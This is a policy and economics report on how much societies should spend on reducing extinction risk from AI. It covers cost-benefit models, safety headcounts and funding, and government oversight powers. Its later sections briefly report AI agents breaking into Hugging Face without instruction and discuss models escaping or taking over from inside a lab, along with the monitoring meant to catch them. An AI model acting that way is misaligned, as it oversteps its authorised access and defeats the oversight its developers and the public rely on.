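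The same check works in dollars. According to Jones's slides, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which is the most effective, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so under Jones's baseline assumptions it is best to spend nothing.

Matching the units means dividing the value of a life by the number of years in the period. For a ten-year period, the answer for each risk is then the one Jones's equation gives for a risk one tenth as large. The last column below shows the results recalculated this way, and the rows for 5% and 10% apply his equation to risks he did not include in his table.

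| Case | Jones's equation, share of GDP a year | With matched units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% risk | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

The simulations have the same problem. A rough recalculation over the same ranges suggests that the best amount would be zero in more than four fifths of the runs with risks up to 2%, and in about half of those with risks up to 10%.

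This removes Jones's strongest claim, that a 1% risk is enough to justify enormous spending on selfish grounds, but the case for a large effort at higher risks remains. Someone who expects a 5% chance of extinction within ten years, and accepts Jones's other assumptions, should still want to spend about 8% of GDP a year, more than double what the United States spends on defence.

### The risk below which spending nothing is best

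The model also implies a break-even risk. Spending should be zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate version of this condition is:

ξ × T × φ × δ₀ × 120 < 1

With the baseline values, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 120, or 300 × δ₀, so spending is zero if the risk is below 1/300, or 0.33%. This calculation uses ξT, which is 5, to approximate the effectiveness term −T × ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93. Using the exact term lowers the break-even risk to 0.24%. With matched units, both thresholds are ten times higher, at 3.3% and 2.4%.

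The lower forecasts can't be used directly in this comparison because they cover much more than ten years. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is only about 0.05% per decade, which is below every version of the threshold, including 0.24%. The AI specialists' 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, which is above Jones's threshold but well below the one with matched units. LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% is below all of them.

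The working range of 1% to 10% by 2100 would be roughly 0.1% to 1.4% per decade if the risk were spread evenly, but most of it probably falls in the years when someone first builds a superintelligence. If those years are within the next decade, nearly all of the 1% to 10% belongs in that decade, and the upper part of the range is well above 2.4%. If they come after 2050, the model implies that waiting is better. Waiting makes sense for measures that work quickly, such as monitoring, but less sense for research that may take decades.

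### How much risk money removes

The break-even risk also depends on Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Nobody has measured this, and no country has ever spent close to that much on such a problem. Even if the guess were right, we could infer little from it about the effect of the first few billion dollars.

On Jones's curve, the first dollar spent is less than one and a half times as effective as the average dollar would be if the entire first year's GDP were spent. The difference could be far greater for a new field with few researchers, where the best opportunities are still open. The model's optimal spending of zero at a 1% risk therefore doesn't show that a government should spend nothing.

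A more useful question is how much risk a particular programme would have to remove to justify its cost. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to the United States alone, before discounting. A programme costing $10 billion a year for a decade would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the programme would have to remove about 1/1,700 of that risk.

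In the August slides, Jones calls it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. To be worthwhile, a decade of that spending would have to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points. On his baseline curve, it would lower a 1% risk by only 0.011 points, which is too little, but a 5% risk by 0.055 points, which is enough. In January 2026 he gave a higher figure of at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). He added that he couldn't name the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", a modest claim that is much easier to defend than the 15.8% figure.

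Some calculations put a value on complete safety, which avoids having to estimate how effective safety work would be. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a future with risky AI to one in which people permanently give up a fixed share of consumption and are certain to get the benefits of AI. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption a year for that certainty, even on estimates they consider consistent with LeCun's. But this is the most people should pay for a guarantee, and no such guarantee is available.

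*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows how a precise result can depend on an assumption about effectiveness. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI developer that divides its computing power between serving customers (45%), making its models more capable (50%) and making them safer (5%). At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from automating its own programming to building systems better than the top human experts, and has a 75% chance of losing control of them. Gan took the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

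The next input to the model is how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan chose the rate at which a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This effect is also a judgement from the worked example, though Gan himself interpreted the pause as coming at the start. He says the results are not estimates.

Given that number, the developer can greatly reduce the danger by moving computing power from customers to safety work. If customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received from the services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, raising the safety share to a steady 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

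Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. The answer depends partly on how many more customers the developer could serve once the research was finished. His framework helps answer that question, but the large fall in risk comes from assuming that safety research works well.

In Jones's model, a nation has to spend a full year's GDP to remove a quarter of the total risk. In Gan's, one developer's customers give up two months of services, which removes about half of the accumulated danger. Neither economist measured these effects, and the gap between them is far larger than most disagreements about the probability of catastrophe.

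Safety work could also backfire by making models more capable, a possibility Gan considers. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful for research. In his exercise, a regulator who has to commit to a plan in advance gains more from learning whether safety work has this effect than from learning whether safety research is unusually weak. A funder should also want to know whether it has this effect before spending $100 billion a year.

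### What countries pay to avoid asteroids

Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, accepts Jones's basic conclusion but doubts that his benchmarks reflect what societies will pay to prevent extinction. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she notes that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that a government buying vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, a country that prevents extinction protects everyone else just as much as itself.

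Asteroids are a closer comparison. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but for years provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier's generous estimate of the total American cost is $3 billion.

She estimates that without these efforts, the annual chance of an asteroid devastating the United States would be about 2.4 in a million. This combines a 1 in 700,000 chance of an impact that might end civilisation with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a smaller impact somewhere on Earth, which has a 2% chance of hitting American territory. She guesses that the programme halved the danger, which lowers the probability by 12 in a million over ten years. Multiplying by 340 million Americans gives about 4,100 expected lives saved, at a cost of roughly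 $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark, after allowing for the ten-year wait, is $7.5 million.

Europe has spent even less per person, and other countries have spent almost nothing. Chevalier sees a risk of free-riding, which could be worse for AI than for asteroid defence because rivals may react. If one country slows its AI development, others may speed up to capture the profits, which would undo some of the benefit.

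The $0.75 million figure reveals less than it seems to, because buyers may value something at far more than they pay for it. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm may value their life very highly. Chevalier's inference works only if the country could have kept buying safety at the same price and chose not to, which is why she assumes constant returns. Even then, removing the remaining half of the danger would cost only another $3 billion, so the shortfall would be small compared with the sums Jones discusses.

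She also calculates as if a smaller asteroid that hit the United States would kill the whole population. Counting only the impacts that might end civilisation raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life. That is well below $7.5 million, so the comparison still holds.

Chevalier offers two explanations besides free-riding. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find it hard to judge small probabilities. Free-riding can't explain the American figure by itself, because she counted only American lives. If those lives were worth $7.5 million each, further protection at $0.75 million per life would have been a bargain for the United States even if no other country contributed. Nor does the public seem to dislike asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew survey she cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not do this work, and 60% called it a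 top priority for the agency.

The asteroid case is therefore better evidence that governments generally handle rare disasters badly than that they have carefully judged extinction to matter little. It suggests that AI risk isn't uniquely neglected. But it doesn't excuse the neglect, because a government that spends millions of dollars to prevent one expected death on the roads needs a reason to spend less to prevent one in a global catastrophe. Anyone who thinks societies value preventing extinction less can put a lower figure into Jones's model, which would then justify a smaller effort.

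Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises the same doubt in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, asking whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. He also suggests climate change as a benchmark, since the United States already spends an estimated 0.6% to 1.2% on preventing it. This is well within the range Jones discusses, so a rich country can sustain spending on this scale against a long-term danger, although the climate threat is more predictable.

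Lashkari's other suggestion would raise the justified amount. Jones treats an uncertain risk as equal to its average, but a more cautious government might plan for the highest probability it considers plausible. If it thought the risk over the next decade could be from 1% to 10%, it would prepare for 10%.

### Whether future people have to count

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a government doesn't need Bostrom's argument from the number of future lives and shouldn't use it. Many citizens don't think it would be a terrible loss if future generations never existed. They also object that the argument would justify imposing extreme hardship on people alive today for a minuscule reduction in the risk.

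Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% for the next one. They assume that a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people out of a population of at most nine billion, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years. They calculate that this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

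Cutting that 1% risk by a tenth would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at the regulators' figure for the value of a life. A government could therefore justify a large programme without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley's case is easier to make for pandemics than for AI, because they can point to specific products such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines. For AI, they mainly call for more alignment research and careful deployment, whose effects are harder to predict.

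With matched units, Jones's baseline depends on counting future generations, although he also says that his argument doesn't need them. At a 1% risk, the best amount to spend is zero if only people now alive count, and 4.9% of GDP a year if one future generation also counts. That generation is the same size as the present population, and Jones values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Most parents and grandparents already care about future people to roughly this extent, so counting one generation this way is a much weaker assumption than valuing 10^16 lives.

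Thorstad doubts that the calculation can use the larger numbers. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the central question is whether humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which existential risk will fall to almost nothing. If it isn't, humanity will face another dangerous century even if it survives this one.

If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, removing only this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected survival, which is valuable but not astronomically so. For example, with a risk of 20% per century, humanity would survive an average of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 more centuries. Removing all the risk this century and none afterwards would raise that average to five. With a risk of 1% per century, the average would rise from 99 to 100.

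Reducing the risk now has astronomical value only if risk stays very low once the present danger has passed. One argument for expecting this is that humanity's wisdom will eventually catch up with its power, and another is that richer societies will be willing to spend more on safety. Thorstad finds neither convincing. Someone worried about AI could reply that a well-aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from later dangers, but that extra prediction needs its own support.

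Even if Thorstad's doubts are right, the risk could still justify a large effort. An extra century includes several generations, and counting just one raised the justified spending at a 1% risk from zero to nearly 5% of GDP.

### The cost of delaying AI's benefits

Spending money on safety is hard to separate from slowing AI down. Lashkari notes that most of the leading proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. A slower pace would mean waiting longer for new medicines and higher incomes, and Jones's 2025 model doesn't count that delay as a loss.

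Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024), examines the other side of this trade-off. In a simple version, each year of using AI raises consumption by about 10% but carries roughly a 1% chance of killing everyone. At the start, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. People should stop using AI when that value rises to ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% chance of losing their lives then cancels out the 10% gain.

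The time it takes to reach that point depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra wealth diminishes. If every 10% rise in income adds the same satisfaction, the value of a year of life climbs slowly, from six to ten over 40 years. By then, the total risk has reached 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If extra goods matter much less to people who are already comfortable, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, according to Jones's later summary.

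Jones finds that even these cautious people would accept an extinction risk of about 25% if AI also halved death rates through better medicine. This result depends on his assumption that they care only about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. That is a strong assumption, because someone who dies of cancer can leave behind children and a world that continues, while extinction ends both. Giving any weight to that difference lowers the acceptable risk.

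The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether delaying advanced AI is justified. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million additional deaths, or nearly 0.4% of the world's population. The delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many people now alive. The threshold is probably lower, because most people who die of disease are old and lose fewer years of life than the average victim of extinction would. New treatments would also take time to reach patients, so the first year of delay might lead to far fewer than 30 million deaths.

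A year's pause could meet this test if the risk were 10% and researchers used the time well, but not if the total risk were 0.38%. Measures that don't delay useful products, such as paying more people to test models for dangerous behaviour, only have to be worth the money spent on them.

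## Counting the people and money devoted to the problem

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the most detailed public count of people working on AI safety. It put the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Two people who each work half their time on safety count as one FTE.

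### How the headcount works

The post's counts come from searching for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visiting their websites, and estimating how many people at each one worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and most are small. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and the research group Apart with 30 each. OpenAI has 15 and Meta has 5, so the big AI developers account for only 90 of the technical researchers, or about 15%.

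The author estimates annual growth at 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. But their 2022 count was only 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, and growing from 400 to 1,100 in three years requires 40% a year. Running the estimated rates backwards from 2025 gives about 340 technical and 230 non-technical FTEs in 2022, so much of the apparent rapid growth in policy work probably comes from a more complete list. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026, but if the same rates held for another year, the total would be about 1,400.

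Several commenters said the count was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said it measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". It misses academics who work on safety without using the label, and many Chinese groups. The commenter also estimated that the center had 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 listed. The author accepted the general point and added that the count also leaves out researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

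Some entries are too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. The technical list also covers misuse as well as misalignment, so it includes people who stop chatbots from explaining how to make weapons.

Other estimates differ by a factor of about ten. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* attributes to 80,000 Hours an estimate of "several thousand people", including researchers at major companies and universities.

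CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a better method to measure the American AI development workforce. It trained a classifier to recognise relevant jobs from their descriptions, ran it on job postings from 2010 to early 2026, and then estimated the number of workers from employee profiles. The same method could find safety researchers at organisations that aren't thought of as safety organisations, though it would still be hard to count people who do the work part-time.

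### Philanthropic money

Donors fund much of the work outside companies and governments. Manifund, a platform for funding public project proposals, often revises its digest of the main funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so figures differ between editions. The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
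| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Staff forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, covering other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | Plan; over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
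| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Forecast for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

The 2025 total fits an independent estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, which puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250–600 million a year. The 2026 total is much less certain. Some money is counted twice because a few of these funders give to one another, but Manifund thinks the overlaps are too small to change the totals much.

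Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied $409 million, or 72%, of the 2025 total. Of this, $324 million came from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. For 2026, its public database showed only $287 million as of the November edition. Three large grants missing from the database, one of which covers two years, would add about $240 million. That would bring the 2026 figure to roughly $530 million, about half the expected $1 billion, with two months left in the year.

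It is also unclear how much of the billion is for AI. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient expect "in the neighborhood of $1 billion in AI grantmaking" from their main donor in 2026, but Manifund's profile describes the billion as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics.

That main donor is a foundation started by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants. A field that gets most of its donations from one couple could shrink quickly if they changed their minds, and their view of which research is promising strongly affects what gets funded.

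Dividing the money by the headcount gives about $515,000 per FTE in 2025 and $1.3 million in 2026. These figures are implausibly high, especially since companies and governments pay many of the people in the count. Either the count misses many people or much of the money goes to things other than current salaries, and probably both. Some grants last several years, and BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people.

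Some of this work would not help with a misaligned superintelligence. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks and young people's use of AI as well as model safety. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a narrower approach, which funds only projects that might delay or avert an unaligned superintelligence and seeks technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. A large part of the $1.85 billion would not meet that standard.

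### Public money and company spending

The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The fund has raised £27 million (about $36 million) in total, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The money is partly private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds.

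The British government gave the body that became the AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its American counterpart. Those starting sums are a poor guide to current spending, and both institutes also study misuse, such as cyberattacks. But the difference is striking, given that most of the leading developers are American.

Company spending is the largest unknown. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety after the Hugging Face incident. According to the newsletter The Deep View, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that the company had moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not give the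 share of computing power that moved.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the 20% applies only to the monitored models, not to all the company's internal use. If monitored work made up 30% of that use, for example, monitoring would add 6% to the total.

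Even 6% could be a large sum at a company that spends billions on computing. By comparison, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face break-in at $4–15 million. A company would want some monitoring for ordinary security even if nobody worried about superintelligence, but someone worried about misalignment would also want it to pay for catching models that exceed their instructions.

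### China's shortage of independent funding

China has almost no donors like these. ChinaTalk reports that independent safety work there has "basically no money", and attributes this more to charity rules than to indifference to the danger. China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could pay for a sizable field. But a 2016 law requires charities to work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which steers donors towards approved causes such as health and education. Another law passed that year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% of it in China.

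Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion for American charities. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, whereas individuals gave most of the American total. A Chinese graduate who worries about AI therefore has few places to work on the risks outside a university or a state body.

The Chinese government does pay for safety research. Shanghai AI Lab, which it backs, produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese work on frontier AI safety. The lab also builds AI models, so safety has to compete with its other goals. China's equivalent of the British and American institutes is a network of people employed elsewhere, so it has no staff or budget of its own. The 2025 headcount still lists it with 10 FTEs, so a figure on such a list doesn't always represent dedicated staff.

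Chinese companies do not obviously fill the gap. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that the leading ones generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. The shortage is not new. In an older Sixth Tone article, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said the Chinese state had yet to make a major investment in safety research, although prominent Chinese academics had signed a call to spend a third of AI research and development funds on safety.

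Chinese state laboratories and universities rarely publish what they spend on AI safety, so the lack of figures doesn't mean that China does almost no safety work. But China lacks money for people whose questions the state and the companies don't already consider important, which is the kind of funding that AI safety began with in the West.

### Comparisons with data centres and other risks

Campaigners often compare these sums with spending on AI itself. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion through 2030, according to Futurism's *OpenAI cuts spending plan*, though the company has since changed its plans. Spread evenly over five years, that is $280 billion a year from one company, or about 150 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

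The ratio is correct but is a poor measure of neglect. Most of the $280 billion would buy buildings, chips and electricity, and the same data centres are used to answer customers' questions, train new models and run safety experiments. If chip prices halved, the ratio would look much better even if nobody hired another safety researcher. Building a data centre to serve customers would make it look worse, even if that did nothing to bring superintelligence closer.

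A more useful ratio would compare what a developer spends on making models safer with what it spends on making them more capable. Gan's model includes such a split, but only as an exercise, and developers don't publish the real figures. Even if they did, work that improves both could be counted as either.

The 2023 statement on extinction put AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, so spending on those two risks is a natural benchmark. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spends roughly $2.5 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, planned to spend $3.5 billion over the five years to 2026, an average of $700 million a year. If AI safety philanthropy does reach $1.85 billion in 2026, it will fall between those two annual figures.

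That is a surprisingly large amount for a field that had 400 people in 2022. But each benchmark is a single programme, and governments also pay for weapons inspections, disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles. The $1.85 billion covers most of the known money for AI safety outside companies. The comparison undermines the claim that almost nobody funds this work, but it doesn't show that there is as much protection against AI as against the other two dangers.

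### A low and a high total

Estimating a yearly total requires combining these published figures with guesses. The low estimate below includes half of the 2025 philanthropic money, assuming the other half went to problems other than misaligned superintelligence. For governments, it includes $18 million a year for the Alignment Project, assuming its $36 million is spread evenly over two years, plus $200,000 for each of the 135 FTEs in the headcount for the British and American institutes and the European AI Office. For companies, it includes $500,000 for each of the 110 technical and policy FTEs listed at the big developers.

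The high estimate includes all philanthropic money expected in 2026 and allows $200 million for government spending. It also assumes that developers have 1,000 safety staff at $1 million each and spend another $4 billion on computing power for safety research and monitoring. The $4 billion is deliberately generous and isn't based on a published figure.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $283M | $1,852M |
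| Governments | $45M | $200M |
| Companies | $55M | $5,000M |
| Total per year | $383M | $7,052M |
| Share of 1% of US GDP ($310 billion) | 0.12% | 2.3% |

Most of the eighteenfold difference comes from company spending. The total is much higher if developers' monitoring counts as work on the problem rather than as a cost of doing business. To reach Jones's benchmark of 1% of GDP, the high total would have to grow about 44-fold and the low one about 800-fold.

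That doesn't settle whether the effort is too small, because the mismatched units in Jones's model make the benchmark doubtful. A less demanding test is whether the benefits of additional spending would exceed its cost. Doubling the high total for a decade would cost about $70 billion. At $10 million a life, this would be worthwhile for the United States alone if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points. If the risk is 1% or more, it seems quite plausible that well-chosen work could lower it by that much, although nobody has measured how much risk the existing spending removes.

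### Whether money is still the limit

Staff at Coefficient, a funder, argue in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field now needs grantmakers more than it needs more money. They say they have ample funds but too few people to spend them well. Many important gaps have attracted no good applications, so the staff have to work out what is missing and find someone to start it, which takes far more time per dollar than judging proposals. They closed an open call for applications to free up time for this work.

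Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety. If 60 people handed out $1.85 billion a year, each would be responsible for about $31 million. Manifund also describes a new Coefficient programme that offers founders between $200,000 and more than $200 million, so this funder is not short of money.

The situation is different for people seeking small grants. In 2026, a project called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 projects received money. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, though UK AISI doesn't say how many of the rest deserved funding. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with $12 million to distribute, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only researchers whom experts have nominated,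 because it has limited capacity to evaluate others.

So good projects go unfunded even while funders have money they can't find good projects to spend on. The main shortage seems to be of people who can tell which projects are good, or who can lead an organisation big enough to use a large grant. Coefficient's staff have an interest in saying so, since they are trying to recruit grantmakers, but the small programmes also suggest it. Fixing the shortage would not be expensive, though training people would take time. Sixty more grantmakers at $300,000 each would cost $18 million, about 1% of the money they would help distribute.

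For now, this lowers the value of an extra donation to a large funder. But the total effort may still be too small, because a field can lack both experienced people and the money it will need once it has them. The limit applies mainly to philanthropy, since a developer can spend more on monitoring its models without a grant, and a government can hire its own inspectors.

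## Assessing how governments treat the risk

It costs a government almost nothing to call superintelligence dangerous. Four questions help show whether it has done more than that:

- Has it acknowledged that people could lose control of an AI system?
- Can it inspect the most capable models without the developer's permission?
- Can it stop a developer from using or releasing one?
- Has it used these powers?

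A power that a government has never used may still work if companies behave better because they know about it. Leaving it unused is a worse sign when the government had good reason to use it, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was at least a good reason to inspect.

In December 2026 the answers were roughly these:

| | Acknowledges loss of control | Can inspect without consent | Can stop a model | Use so far |
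|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes, once a model is on the market; disputed before that | Yes, with the same limit | Requests for information |
| United States, federal | Yes | No dedicated power | No dedicated power | Investigation under general law |
| US states | Yes, in California's law | Mostly through reports and audits | No dedicated power | California subpoena to OpenAI |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No dedicated power | No dedicated power | Voluntary testing only |
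| China | Yes | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes, for the same services | None known over loss of control |

### The European Union

The EU has the most complete set of powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control.

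The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are inadequate, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission says it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure testing facilities. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

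So far the AI Office has used only the mildest of these powers. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, neither of which concerns losing control of a model. A separate set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office decided that their voluntary disclosures about their summer incidents were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By mid-October the Commission had not announced any breach or penalty.

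The EU's AI Act may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), calls this a structural gap, because the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that many specialists think the Act does not apply to tests of internal models, but a Commission official argues that it can apply when a model escapes and affects the European market. Some of the agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and this supports the Commission's case.

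The gap matters more for superintelligence than for most products. If the specialists are right, Europe's power to recall a model would come too late to stop a system that tried to take over from inside the laboratory.

### The United States

The federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

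On 3 December officials met the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business) to set dates. Each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

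These commitments are more specific than most voluntary pledges, and they address the kind of failure that happened in July. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own standards, and a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment but no fine. Similarly, TVW reports that intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release under a partnership the developers chose to join, so a developer could leave.

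Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting in October, it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The administration has acknowledged the problem, though a report is not binding on developers.

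The founding memorandum of the Justice Department's new task force instead concerns the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It also calls for proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". A model that breaks into a company without being asked to doesn't fit well into these categories of misuse.

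Existing law gives authorities some power to investigate AI companies. The newsletter thezvi relays reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over hacking incidents and loss of control, and that California's attorney general has served a subpoena on OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. These powers can help investigators find out what happened, but legislators did not create them for judging whether a model is safe enough to train.

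Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence, pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, according to Common Dreams. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has at least one Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. If the bills don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will expire and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

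Democrats won both chambers in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). That makes hearings and votes more likely, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A binding federal law before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### California, New York and Illinois

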